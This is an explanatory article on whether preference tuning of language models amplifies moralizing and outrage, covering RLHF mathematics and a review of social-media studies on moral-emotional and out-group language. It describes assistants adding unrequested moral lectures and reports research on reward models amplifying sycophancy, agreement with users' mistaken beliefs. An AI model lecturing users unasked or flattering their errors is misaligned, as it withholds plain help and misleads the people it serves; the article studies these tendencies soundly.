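# Do preference-tuned language models learn to moralize and provoke outrage?

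## What moralizing, outrage and preference tuning mean

A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers train it further to make it an assistant. Preference tuning is the part of this further training that uses judgments of which of several answers is better. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes preference tuning as largely a matter of style and of human preferences that are hard to quantify.

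On social media, people show approval by sharing posts. Brady, Wills and colleagues (2017), in *Emotion shapes the diffusion of moralized content in social networks*, found that political posts were retweeted about 20% more for each additional word that was both moral and emotional. If raters favor the same kind of wording, preference tuning might teach assistants to moralize and stir up anger. Testing this requires defining "moralizing" and "outrage", because each has several meanings in ordinary speech.

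### Four terms and four texts

Moral-emotional language consists of words that carry both a moral judgment and an emotion, such as "shame" or "evil". Researchers often count it with word lists. The 2017 study took an existing dictionary of moral words and another of emotional words, and classed any word that appears in both, such as "hate", as moral-emotional. This method is easy to apply but misses some words, such as "diabolical", as Brady, Crockett and Van Bavel (2020) point out in *The MAD Model of Moral Contagion*. They explain that the lists rest on the idea that expressing a moral emotion reliably signals that something bears on the good of society. Their typical example is outrage. Sadness doesn't reliably signal this, since people also grieve for an old pet that died of natural causes.

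Out-group language is words that refer to a rival group, in most studies the opposing political party. Referring to a group is easily confused with being hostile to it. The central measure in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* is whether a post is about the political out-group, not whether it expresses animosity. *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, a study of posts on the war in Ukraine, used a separate classifier for hostility, which it defined as hostility, derogation or dislike toward Russia or Russians. Under that definition, a post that criticizes Russia counts as hostile even if the criticism is justified.

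Moralizing, as used here, means producing text that gives moral judgments, lessons or duties the user did not ask for, or more of them than the question needs, so identifying it requires knowing the question. Provoking outrage means producing text that makes readers angry at a person or group for a supposed moral wrong, so whether a text does this depends on who reads it. Four invented texts show how the two differ.

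Suppose a user asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon. The assistant lists three fares and adds: "Before you book, consider whether you need to go. Each of us has a duty to fly less, and a responsible traveller would look at the train." This lecture will annoy some people, but it won't make anyone angry at a wrongdoer.

A supporter of one local party posts about the other: "On Tuesday the Harbour Party voted itself a 12% pay rise. On Wednesday it closed the children's ward." The post contains no moral vocabulary, but readers conclude for themselves that the party did wrong, and get angry.

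A user asks whether prison guards did wrong in a documented case of abuse. Because the user has asked for a moral judgment, strong words are appropriate when the assistant answers, "Yes. They beat men who had already surrendered, which was cruel, and their superiors' silence was shameful."

A candidate's aide asks an assistant for a stump speech, and the assistant writes, "Our opponents sold your water to their friends and called it reform. It is a disgrace, and on Thursday we throw them out."

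| Text | Moral-emotional language | Out-group language | Moralizing | Provoking outrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight lecture | no | no | yes | no |
| Hospital post | no | yes | no | yes |
| Condemnation of the guards | yes | no | no | possibly, with reason |
| Campaign speech | yes | yes | no | yes, on request |

A count of moral-emotional words would flag the condemnation and the speech, the two texts somebody asked for, but not the lecture or the hospital post. A word count is therefore not enough to tell whether tuning makes models preachy or inflammatory, and a finding about one column of the table does not apply to another.

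### How preference tuning works

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, describes the method that later ones are based on. Developers begin with a starting model, which here means the model before the preference tuning being discussed. It has usually already learned the question-and-answer format by imitating good examples. The model generates several answers to each of many prompts, and a rater, a person who compares or scores answers, judges which are better. The InstructGPT raters ranked between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine provides 36 pairwise comparisons.

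Raters disagree with one another, so developers treat their choices as matters of probability. The usual tool is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It gives every answer a hidden score r, and the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

The probability that an answer wins depends only on the gap between the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, a gap of 0.2 gives the higher-scoring answer 55%, and a gap of 1 gives it 73%. Inverting the formula converts a win rate (the share of comparisons that an answer wins) into a gap, which equals the natural logarithm of wins divided by losses.

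Humans can't rate every answer a model might produce, so developers next train a reward model to stand in for the raters. The reward model is a language model altered to output a single number instead of text. Training adjusts it so that its numbers, put through the Bradley-Terry formula, make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. In the basic setup, raters don't record the reasons for their choices. If an answer won because it was accurate but also sounded indignant, that comparison alone doesn't show which quality mattered, and the reward model has to distinguish their effects across many examples.

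Finally the developers train the language model itself to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, while a penalty holds it near its starting point:

maximize: average reward − β × (divergence from the starting model)

The divergence is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio between the tuned model's probability for an answer and the starting model's, averaged over the answers the tuned model gives. The setting β controls the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for answers like those it learned from. Without the penalty, a language model can drift toward odd text that happens to score well.

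This objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive in full. Take the starting probability of each answer, multiply it by exp(reward/β), and divide by whatever constant Z makes the results sum to one. Call the resulting distribution q. A little algebra turns the objective into β log Z minus β times the divergence of the tuned model from q. The first term does not depend on the tuned model, and a divergence is never below zero, so the best the model can do is to equal q:

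tuned probability = starting probability × exp(reward/β) / Z

Direct preference optimization is designed to reach the same solution by training on the preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rejection sampling, a simpler method, fine-tunes the model on the outputs of its own that the reward model scores highest.

Preference tuning is now one of several training stages. In the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers also run large amounts of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, and some train specialist models and merge their skills into one. Most of the popular datasets for direct preference methods now use a strong model, rather than people, to judge other models' answers, so the preferences a model learns may be a machine's approximation of human ones.

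### From 5% to 28%

The exponential in the solution can turn a slight preference into a large change in how often a model moralizes. Suppose answers with a moral reproach win 55% of comparisons against otherwise equally good answers. The reproach then adds ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2, to the reward. With β at 0.1, the default in the experiments of Rafailov and colleagues, the solution multiplies the odds of a reproach by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. If the starting model included a reproach in 5% of its answers, the odds rise from 5/95, or about 0.053, to 0.39, a frequency of about 28%.

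The result depends heavily on the inputs. A 60% win rate would raise the same habit from 5% to 75%, and a 45% win rate would cut it to under 1%. With β at 0.5, which Rafailov and colleagues used for summarization, the 55% win rate raises it only to 7%. The calculation shows that a bias too small to notice in a batch of ratings can become large after training, whether it is for or against moralizing. It does not predict how any real model will behave.

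Training also doesn't simply reproduce the raters' split of opinion. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that this would happen only if the penalty weight β were 1 and the starting model gave every valid answer the same probability, which no language model does. Without the penalty, a 51-to-49 majority is enough to make the model give the majority's answer every time.

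The example leans on several simplifications. One is that the reproach adds the same 0.2 everywhere and that answers with and without it are alike in all other respects that affect the score. Real lectures take up space and may come attached to less useful answers. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give the exact rule for any yes-or-no feature without this assumption. In the notation used here, with p for the feature's starting frequency,

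change in frequency = p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

where M₁ is the average of exp(reward/β) among the starting model's answers that have the feature, and M₀ the same average among those that lack it. Two things follow. A habit that the starting model almost never shows, or almost always shows, has little room to move under moderate pressure. And since exponentials favor extremes, a few very high-scoring indignant answers can make indignation more common even if indignant answers score worse on average.

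The example also treats the 55% as uniform across pairs. If the rate varies, an overall win rate above one half does not settle which way a model will move. Suppose a reproach wins 58% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 2% of the time in the tenth, where raters find it insufferable. It wins 52% of comparisons overall, but its average on the logarithmic scale used by the reward is below zero, so light training would make reproaches rarer. Shapira and colleagues make the general point that rare but heavy losses can outweigh many mild wins.

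The remaining assumptions are that rater choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, that the reward model has learned them from unlimited data, and that training reaches the optimum. None of these holds exactly. Reward models learn from a finite number of comparisons, and training usually stops at an approximation of the optimum, which may produce a smaller shift than predicted or a distorted one.

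### The argument in four premises

With the terms and the machinery in place, the worry about tuned models becomes an argument that people can check piece by piece:

1. On social media, moral-emotional and out-group language spreads further than other language.
2. Approving of a model's answer resembles sharing a post, so raters favor the same language.
3. Reward models learn this preference from the raters' choices.
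4. Optimization against the reward model amplifies it.

If all four premises are true, tuned models should moralize more and provoke more outrage than the models they start from. Each premise can be false even if the others are true.

The claim about spread might hold only for some topics and platforms, or it might reflect who writes such posts rather than how they word them. Even if it is solid, inferring ratings from sharing is a large step. Someone who shares an angry post is usually joining an attack on a third party, whereas someone who rates the flight lecture may mark it down because the reproach could as well be aimed at them. The argument also switches between columns of the table above, because the evidence on spread concerns words while the conclusion concerns lectures and anger.

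Raters' indignation may also fail to influence the reward model. If their lapses into indignation are independent and cancel out on average, the effect fades as comparisons accumulate, but a shift that many raters share persists. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) traces how such a shift can enter the reward model and change the probabilities of different responses, and notes that its size in real systems is still unmeasured.

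Amplification has the firmest support of the four, but the direct test was on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, rather than on moralizing or outrage. Shapira and colleagues had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each of many prompts that contained an error, and scored them all with public reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. They then sampled several fresh answers per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Sampling more answers made the chosen one sycophantic more often on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the rest. For moralizing and outrage, then, most of the uncertainty is about what raters like and what reward models learn from them.

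The conclusion could also be true without the first two premises. Raters might favor a moral aside because it looks conscientious, which has nothing to do with why people retweet, and the reward model would learn that preference just as readily.

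## Do moral and emotional words make posts spread?

The first premise of the argument relies heavily on a single 2017 finding by Brady and colleagues, that each moral-emotional word in a tweet was associated with 20% more retweets. They studied tweets about three American political disputes. Other researchers have since disputed whether the pattern holds for other topics and whether the words cause the extra retweets.

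### The 2017 study

The data were 563,312 tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, posted in the last months of 2015. A program counted words from three lists in each tweet. One list had 329 words that are moral but not emotional, such as "duty". Another had 819 that are emotional but not moral, such as "fear". The third had 159 moral-emotional words, which are both. To check the lists, the team showed 50 people unlabeled sets of words and asked which set best combined morality and emotion. The moral-emotional set got 76% of the votes.

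Retweet counts are awkward to analyze, because most tweets get none and a few get thousands. In these data only 23% to 30% of tweets, depending on the topic, got even one. The team therefore used negative binomial regression, a method for counts that vary far more than a simple random process would produce. In outline, the model is

log(expected retweets) = a + b₁ × (moral-emotional words) + b₂ × (moral-only words) + b₃ × (emotional-only words) + controls

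The controls included the tweet author's follower count, whether Twitter had verified the account, and whether the tweet had a link, picture or video. The regression estimates b₁, and exp(b₁) is the incidence rate ratio for moral-emotional words. This ratio is the factor by which the expected number of retweets changes with each additional such word, when the other variables in the model stay the same. A ratio of 1 means no difference, 1.20 means 20% more retweets, and 0.90 means 10% fewer.

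| Topic | Tweets | Moral-only words | Emotional-only words | Moral-emotional words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun control | 102,328 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.19 |
| Same-sex marriage | 47,373 | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.17 |
| Climate change | 413,611 | 1.04 | 1.08 | 1.24 |

The well-known 20% is the average of the right-hand column. The column for moral-only words matters just as much for the argument about language models, because it shows almost no effect. "Duty", the reproachful word in the example of the flight lecture, is a moral-only word. So even if everyone accepted the 2017 results, they would give little reason to expect dry lectures about duties to spread well, because the increases were for more emotional language. On same-sex marriage, moral content hardly seems to matter, since a merely emotional word went with 15% more retweets and a moral-emotional one with 17%.

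### What 1.20 and 1.12 mean for one post

Because the model works on a logarithmic scale, the per-word ratios multiply. At 1.20 per word, a post with three moral-emotional words would be expected to get 1.20³ = 1.73 times as many retweets as a similar post with none. At 1.12, the average from a later meta-analysis, it would get 1.12³ = 1.40 times as many. A post that would otherwise average 10 retweets would average about 17 at the higher ratio or 14 at the lower. Someone whose posts average half a retweet would instead average about 0.9 or 0.7, a difference they would probably not notice.

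Three moral-emotional words is a lot for a tweet. *How Real is Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks?* (Burton, Cruz and Hahn, 2019) reports an average of 0.23 per tweet in the 2017 data. The figures for three words therefore depend on the model's assumption that the third word multiplies retweets by as much as the first, and few tweets are available to test it.

The ratio of 1.12 means that the average number of retweets is 12% higher, not that a tweet is 12% more likely to be shared. A few widely shared tweets can raise the average by themselves. In a set of 1,000 tweets where 700 get no retweets, 299 get one each and one gets 701, the average is exactly 1. If the most shared tweet had got 821 retweets instead, the average would be 1.12, but the number of tweets shared at least once would still be 300.

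The regression compares different tweets, mostly by different people (70% of the users appear in the data only once). Brady and colleagues describe their results in terms of adding a word to a given tweet, but we can't infer from the ratio of 1.20 what would happen if an author added "shameful" to hers.

### Praise spreads too, and mostly among friends

Moral-emotional language includes both warm and angry words, so the team tested positive and negative words separately. The results varied by topic. On climate change, each negative word was associated with 31% more retweets, while positive words showed no clear association (3% more). On same-sex marriage, each positive word was associated with 92% more retweets and each negative word with 13% fewer. Those tweets come from the months after the US Supreme Court legalized same-sex marriage nationwide, when "#lovewins" was a common hashtag and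 most of what people wrote on the subject was happy. On gun control, both kinds of words were associated with more retweets, though the result for positive words was borderline.

A separate, exploratory analysis of single emotions gave equally mixed results. Anger went with more sharing on climate change and less on same-sex marriage. Disgust had no significant effect on any topic. Only sadness had a consistent result, with about 27% fewer retweets. The 2017 study therefore doesn't prove that outrage spreads, because the finding for anger on climate change was reversed on same-sex marriage. The results suggest that people pass on moral feeling that fits the mood of the conversation they are in.

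People also share moral-emotional posts mainly within their own political camp. The team used follower networks to classify users as liberal or conservative, then counted each tweet's retweets from the author's own side and from the other side. The factor by which each moral-emotional word multiplied retweets was 20% higher among allies than among opponents on gun control, with a confidence interval that starts at 1.00 (no difference), and 34% higher on climate change. For same-sex marriage the estimate was 10% higher, but the interval runs from 0.61 to 1.98, too wide to show a difference in either direction. On climate change, the gap between allies and opponents was larger among conservatives. A later study of political messages on Twitter also found a stronger effect for conservatives. According to PsyPost's *Study moral emotional messages were especially contagious for conservatives in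 2016*, conservatives, including Donald Trump, benefited more from moral-emotional words that year than liberals did.

### The same test on other tweets

Burton, Cruz and Hahn twice tested whether moral-emotional words make political posts spread in tweets that the original team didn't choose. Their 2019 conference paper covered five new datasets. The effect appeared in only one of them, a set of tweets about the Mueller report on the investigation into Trump's 2016 campaign, where the ratio was 1.33. When they pooled all five, the ratio was 0.90, although 71% of the pooled data came from #MeToo.

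Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021) added tweets about COVID-19 for the journal version of their paper, *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*. They first reran the original analysis on the data the 2017 team had released and got the same three ratios. When they removed the controls, the ratio for same-sex marriage fell from 1.17 to 1.08, no longer clearly different from 1. The ratio for climate change fell from 1.24 to 1.15, and the ratio for gun control rose from 1.19 to 1.36. These changes are hard to reconcile with a remark in the 2017 article that the controls made almost no difference.

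The table below shows their results for the new datasets, before any controls. An asterisk marks a ratio statistically distinguishable from 1. The last column is for a test described after the table.

| Topic of the tweets | Tweets | Per moral-emotional word | Per letter X, Y or Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | 172,697 | 1.15* | 1.08* |
| #MeToo | 151,035 | 0.91* | 1.13* |
| Mueller report | 39,068 | 1.28* | 1.12* |
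| 2016 US election | 8,233 | 1.02 | 1.01* |
| Brexit result | 5,660 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Women's March | 3,778 | 1.01 | 0.89* |

Burton and colleagues fairly count this as two successes in six, but the four failures are not equally informative. The Brexit and Women's March datasets are small, and their confidence intervals (0.72 to 1.13, and 0.77 to 1.38) are consistent with both no effect and a 12% rise. The election dataset contains only tweets with more than 1,000 retweets, so it can show how widely shared tweets differ from each other, but not how they differ from the many tweets that nobody shares. Only #MeToo is a clear counterexample. It has over 150,000 tweets on a morally charged subject, and each moral-emotional word was associated with 9% fewer retweets.

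When Burton and colleagues applied the 2017 controls to the COVID-19 tweets, one of the two successes, the ratio fell from 1.15 to 1.01, with an interval of 0.99 to 1.04 that excludes even a 5% rise. The same controls barely changed the ratio for the Mueller tweets, from 1.28 to 1.27. The other four datasets lacked the information on authors and attachments needed to run the check. One of them was #MeToo, so the strongest evidence against the effect is also a raw correlation.

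Burton and colleagues point out that three studies of emotion and retweeting used three different sets of controls, and that each set is defensible. An author's number of followers seems an obvious control, since it affects retweets and exists before the author writes the tweet. It is harder to decide whether to control for links and pictures, because people choose them along with the wording. It is also hard to decide whether to drop outliers. In a reaction-time experiment, researchers can drop a response ten times slower than average, because it means that the participant wasn't paying attention. But a tweet with 100,000 retweets isn't an error, and it may be what the study is supposed to explain.

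They handled this with a specification curve analysis, which runs every defensible version of a regression and compares the results. They varied the controls and the number of most-shared tweets they dropped (0, 10, 100 or 1,000). This produced about 40 regressions on moral-emotional words for COVID-19, about 40 for the Mueller report and 28 for #MeToo. The median results, converted into ratios, were 1.20 for COVID-19, 1.11 for the Mueller report and 0.98 for #MeToo. Depending on the topic and the specification, a researcher could in good faith report a positive effect, a negative effect or none.

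### The letters X, Y and Z

In the best-known part of the critique, Burton and colleagues ran a deliberately absurd test. They counted the letters X, Y and Z in each tweet, put that count through the same kind of regression, and found "XYZ contagion" in four of the six datasets. They also compared the models by the Akaike information criterion, which scores how well a model fits, with a penalty for each extra parameter. By this measure, the letter count predicted retweets better than the count of moral-emotional words in five of the six datasets, though in one of the five, the Women's March, more of these letters went with fewer retweets. In two datasets, the letter count also did better than the full model, which included all three kinds of word. Its results were also more consistent across specifications, with a median ratio above 1 on all three topics they examined, while the median ratio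 for moral-emotional words was not above 1 on all three.

They recall a precedent in epidemiology, where standard regressions on health records had made acne, headaches and even height look contagious.

The letter Z is unlikely to make people share things, so something else must explain the correlation. Longer tweets contain more letters of every kind, and they may be shared more for other reasons. Y also occurs in "you", "my" and "they", so the count partly reflects how personally a tweet addresses its readers. Either explanation would also apply to moral-emotional words, because longer tweets have more room for those too.

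That is about as far as the joke goes. It shows that with a hundred thousand tweets, a "significant" ratio well above 1 is cheap, and that passing the test on several topics doesn't make a feature a cause. It does not show that the correlation for moral-emotional words has the same innocent source as the one for letters. There was a theory about the words beforehand and none about the letters, and the two ratios aren't on the same scale, since one is per word and the other per letter. A tougher benchmark would be a thousand random word lists, each about as common in tweets as the moral-emotional list. If the real list stood far above nearly all of them, the XYZ result would lose most of its sting. (Burton and colleagues couldn't run even the letter test on the original tweets, because the released data lacked the retweet counts that their method needed.)

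Burton and colleagues raised a more ordinary worry in 2019, which may also be more serious. People who follow each other tend to be alike, which sociologists call homophily. Suppose that committed partisans use more moral-emotional words and also have committed followers, who retweet nearly everything. Tweets with those words would then get more retweets even if the wording had no effect on followers. This would also explain the finding that moral-emotional tweets spread mainly among allies. Comparing tweets by the same author, with and without such words, would help address the problem, but that is hard in a dataset where most authors appear only once.

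### The original team's answer

The original team responded by repeating the 2017 analysis on five newer American controversies: Brett Kavanaugh's confirmation to the Supreme Court, the budget standoff over a border wall, the ban on transgender people in the military, the death of George Floyd, and masks in the pandemic. Hendrix (2021) described the preprint in April 2021, in *Psychologists observe moral contagion on Facebook & Twitter*. The published version, *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (Brady, Rathje and colleagues, 2025), followed in late 2025 and reports a ratio of 1.15 across 849,266 posts. The team had preregistered the study, meaning they publicly fixed the analysis before running it. They also report finding the effect again when they used a language model, GPT-3.5, instead of word lists to identify moral-emotional content.

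The same paper includes a meta-analysis that combines the estimates from all 27 available studies, which came from five laboratories and covered 4,821,006 messages. The pooled ratio is 1.12, with a confidence interval of 1.06 to 1.19, according to the abstract that Northwestern University's business school lists with the published paper. An online atlas of replications quotes the abstract with a ratio of 1.13 and an interval of 1.06 to 1.20. The difference is too small to matter, since a post with three moral-emotional words would get 40% more retweets at the first ratio and 44% more at the second.

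The replication answers part of the critique. If the 2017 result had been a fluke of three topics, the average over 27 studies should have been close to 1, meaning no effect, and it wasn't. The original 20% was too high as a general estimate, as the paper acknowledges. Preregistration also addresses the suspicion that researchers ran many regressions and published the one they liked, but it doesn't settle which regression is right. Burton and colleagues had pointed out before the replication was published that a plan made in advance commits researchers to one analysis, and that other defensible analyses may still give different results.

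The meta-analysis can't show whether moral-emotional words cause posts to spread. If followers of moralistic authors are keener to retweet, that will be true in most of the 27 studies, and combining them gives a more precise estimate of a correlation with the same flaw. The six datasets in the table above illustrate the problem. With each dataset weighted equally, the geometric mean of the ratios is about 1.03 for both moral-emotional words and the letters X, Y and Z. The match to two decimals is luck, but no amount of averaging would have revealed that the letters were a deliberately absurd predictor.

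The pooled interval of 1.06 to 1.19 is a range for the average effect across topics. The effect on a single topic can lie well outside it, as it did for #MeToo (0.91) and the Mueller report (1.28). For a post about a new topic, such as housing policy, moral-emotional words would probably increase sharing slightly, but a decrease would not be surprising.

William Brady and Jay Van Bavel were first and last author on both the 2017 study and this one. The underlying studies came from five laboratories, but the people who originally proposed the effect chose how to combine them. That is normal in psychology and no sign of anything wrong, but it is a reason to value a check by outsiders.

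### A check by outsiders

In *Revisiting Moral Contagion Theory in Social Media Data*, Cheng, Rice and colleagues (2025) re-examined the three topics from 2017 and the six from the 2021 critique. Instead of word lists, they used a language model, GPT-4.1-nano, to judge whether each tweet had moral content. In their preliminary results, moral content has a significant positive relationship with retweets in seven of the nine datasets. Several of the ratios are large, including 3.73 for gun control and 3.35 for COVID-19, and the relationship for #MeToo changes from negative (0.91) to positive (1.92). Same-sex marriage (0.97) and the Women's March (1.03) show no significant relationship. The researchers conclude that the results strengthen the theory of moral contagion.

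There are two reasons to be cautious about these ratios. First, they are for moral content after adjusting for moral-emotional words, and the 2017 study found almost no effect for that category. If moral content alone does triple retweets on gun control, then the original claim that moral content needs emotion to spread is wrong, at least on that topic. Second, the effect sizes are hard to compare. Classifying a whole tweet as moral or not, as the language model does, captures a bigger difference than counting one extra word from a list, so a larger ratio is not surprising.

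The comparison column also seems to mix two different measures. For the three topics from 2017, its word-list ratios equal those Brady and colleagues gave for moral-only words (0.98, 0.99 and 1.04). For five of the other six topics, they equal those Burton and colleagues gave for moral-emotional words. If so, the flip in #MeToo may partly come from comparing different measures. These problems don't invalidate a work in progress, but for now the reanalysis mainly shows how much the answer depends on what one counts as moral. Because it uses the same tweets as the earlier studies, it adds no new topics and can't separate the effects of words from those of authors any better than they could.

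### Experiments on sharing

Experiments can resolve the dispute over causes by changing a message's wording and measuring how people respond. *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression* (Brady and Van Bavel, 2025) reports five such experiments, all preregistered, with 2,498 participants. Including moral-emotional expressions in political messages raised people's stated intention to share them on social media.

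An experiment of this kind rules out both the XYZ objection and the homophily objection. The researchers decide which messages contain the words, so the words can't be a proxy for an author's fame or loyal following. Burton and colleagues had called for combining field data with controlled experiments. They had always allowed that moral contagion might exist, and their critique was about what researchers can prove from tweets alone.

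Two limits remain. First, some people who tick "likely to share" in a survey wouldn't share the post when it means putting their name to it in front of friends and colleagues. Reported intentions also can't be converted into retweets, so the experiments support the direction of the 1.12 figure but not its size. Second, a moral-emotional expression conveys emotion but also shows which side the writer is on and how strongly they feel about it, and readers may be responding to that.

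The other results suggest that partisanship is a large part of why people share moral-emotional messages. Strong partisans and people with more extreme views were more willing to share them, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly they felt about the issue itself, such as guns or the climate. Experiments that tried to increase sharing by briefly reminding people of their political identity had mixed results. The tendency to share these messages therefore looks more like a lasting trait of some users than a reaction that any message can trigger.

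Brady and Van Bavel also found that people saw partisans who shared moral-emotional messages as more strongly identified with their own side and less open-minded. People on the other side also saw them as less worth talking to. This gives partisans a motive for sharing that has little to do with whether the message is good or whether they enjoyed reading it. They can show loyalty by sharing an indignant post, and doing so hurts their reputation only with people whose opinions may not matter to them.

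Moral wording can also discourage people from sharing. Dolan (2026), in *Liberals hesitate to share progressive causes framed with conservative moral language*, describes a study in the *Journal of Experimental Social Psychology* in which liberals were less willing to publicly back a cause they agreed with when the message appealed to values usually associated with conservatives. We would expect this if people share partly to show allegiance, but it is hard to explain if moral words simply grab attention.

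### Anger in the reader

The evidence above concerns the words in a message, but other research examines anger in the reader. Petrova (2026), in *Moral anger overrides credibility and accelerates the spread of misinformation online*, reports a finding from the journal *Cognition and Emotion* that people who feel moral anger become more likely to share false information. They pay less attention to whether the source is credible, and they decide faster. The researchers interpret this to mean that angry people need less reason to share something.

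If that is right, anger increases sharing partly because angry readers skip a check for accuracy that would have stopped them from sharing some posts. Anger would then help false stories spread more than true ones, because the check would have stopped fewer true ones. This could happen even with a message that has no moral vocabulary. The Harbour Party post, for example, might make a reader angry enough to share it without asking whether the children's ward had really closed.

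## Do attacks on the other side make posts spread?

The invented post about the Harbour Party has no moral-emotional words, so research on moral contagion can't explain why anyone would share it. But it does name a rival. In *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), Steve Rathje, Jay Van Bavel and Sander van der Linden found that naming the other side was associated with more sharing, and that this association was much stronger than the one for moral-emotional words.

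### Counting names

The team collected 2,730,215 posts, most of them from 2016 to 2020, from the Facebook and Twitter accounts of American news outlets and members of Congress. They classified the outlets as liberal or conservative using a published media bias chart, and the politicians by party.

They then made a word list for each side, containing the names of its 100 best-known politicians and its current members of Congress, and about ten identity terms such as "leftist" or "conservative". A word from the Republican list counted as out-group language in a post by a Democrat or a liberal outlet, and as in-group language in a post by a Republican or a conservative outlet. For example, "Trump" in a *New York Times* tweet was an out-group word. They took the positive, negative and moral-emotional words from existing dictionaries. They then used a regression to predict the logarithm of each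 post's shares from its counts of all five kinds of words, controlling for followers, links and images.

The table shows the factor by which each additional word multiplied shares.

| Accounts | Platform | Out-group word | In-group word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal media | Twitter | 1.46 | 1.10 |
| Liberal media | Facebook | 1.57 | 1.00 |
| Conservative media | Twitter | 1.29 | 1.23 |
| Conservative media | Facebook | 1.35 | 1.37 |
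| Democrats in Congress | Twitter | 2.13 | 0.75 |
| Democrats in Congress | Facebook | 1.58 | 1.02 |
| Republicans in Congress | Twitter | 2.80 | 0.85 |
| Republicans in Congress | Facebook | 1.65 | 1.20 |

The average for out-group words is 1.67, with a confidence interval of 1.40 to 2.00. The average for in-group words is 1.05, which is not clearly different from 1. Moral-emotional words average 1.10, close to the results of the moral contagion studies, while negative words average 1.14 and positive words 0.95. The team's much-quoted statement that out-group language is 6.7 times as strong as moral-emotional language comes from dividing the 67% increase for out-group words by the 10% increase for moral-emotional words. A post would need five or six moral-emotional words to match one mention of the other party.

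The effect varied widely around the average. Members of Congress on Twitter got by far the largest increases, and conservative outlets on Facebook got as large an increase from mentioning their own side as from mentioning the other.

The effect remained when the team counted only identity terms and left out politicians' names, so it was probably not all due to Donald Trump, who was constantly in the news in those years. Identity terms alone gave 1.91, the most famous politicians 1.82, and the full list of members of Congress 1.43. In-group words also mark a post as political, but on average they made no clear difference, so the effect probably doesn't arise just because political posts spread better than other posts.

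### What the 67% refers to

Rathje and colleagues describe their main result as a 67% increase in the odds of a share. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so a 67% increase in the odds is a smaller increase in the chance, though many readers will confuse the two. If a post has a 20% chance of being shared, its odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Multiplying by 1.67 gives odds of about 0.42, which is a chance of 29%. For a post that starts at 80%, the odds rise from 4 to 6.68 and the chance only to 87%.

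The regression predicted logged share counts, so 1.67 multiplies the number of shares a typical post gets, and "odds" is also the wrong word for it. A post that would otherwise get 100 shares would get 167 with one out-group word. Taking logarithms also keeps a few viral posts from having too much influence on the result, as they can when a study compares average counts.

The popular version of the finding, that posts about the other side get twice as many shares, comes from a separate comparison. Posts that named only the out-group got 2.32 times as many shares as posts that named only the in-group. *F*** You Biden* (Singh, Mondal and Menczer, 2026) cites the 2021 study for a larger difference, roughly fourfold.

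### The name or the attack?

A list of names can't distinguish an attack from a news report. One of the most shared posts in the liberal media data, with 82,886 shares, only announced that Trump had been impeached.

Yu, Casas and Wojcieszak (2023), in *Partisanship on social media*, used machine learning to classify the tone of tweets by 564 American politicians. Of the tweets that discussed either party, 29% were negative about the other party, 9% were positive about it and 4% were neutral, so roughly three in ten mentions of the other party were not attacks. The median attack got 22 retweets, while the median tweet praising the politician's own party got 9, and the difference remained after controls for topic, follower count and time of day. Because these two groups of tweets differ in both target and tone, we can't separate the effects of each from this comparison.

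A later study comes closer to separating the effect of hostility from the effect of mentioning a party. In *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to judge whether each of 62,118 partisan Facebook posts from July 2024 expressed hostility toward the other side. After controlling for whether a post mentioned either party, they found that in the first week of the data, hostile posts got 43% more engagement than other posts for conservative accounts and 47% more for liberal accounts. Hostility therefore appears to add to engagement beyond any effect of mentioning a party.

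Facebook users' emoji reactions, which include a heart for "love" and an angry face, show the same pattern. In Rathje and colleagues' Facebook data, each out-group word multiplied angry reactions by 2.19, while each in-group word multiplied "love" reactions by 1.57. Lewsey reports in *Slamming political rivals may be the most effective way to go viral* that, for the *New York Times* alone, an out-group word was associated with 71% more retweets and 319% more angry reactions.

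Out-group words increased ridicule about as much as anger. For liberal outlets, an out-group word multiplied laughing reactions by 2.92 and angry ones by 3.33. For conservative outlets, laughing reactions rose more, by a factor of 2.47 compared with 1.83 for angry ones.

These numbers measure readers' feelings, so they are closer to measuring provoked outrage, as defined at the start, than any count of moral words. They also support the warning that word counts miss provoked outrage, because the emotional dictionaries predicted Facebook reactions only weakly. The team concluded that emotional words taken out of context may be a poor measure of the emotions a post evokes.

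### Whose followers, and whose feed

All the posts in the 2021 study came from politicians and news outlets, and the team had no data on who shared them, but the sharers were probably not a cross-section of the public. Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) found in *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter* that the minority who follow such accounts strongly prefer their own side, so a senator who attacks the other party is speaking mainly to people who already dislike it. A wider audience may react differently. *Why Twitter Sometimes Rewards What Most People Disapprove of* reports that senators' tweets dismissing their opponents got more likes and retweets than tweets engaging with them constructively, while the broader public, if anything, preferred the constructive ones.

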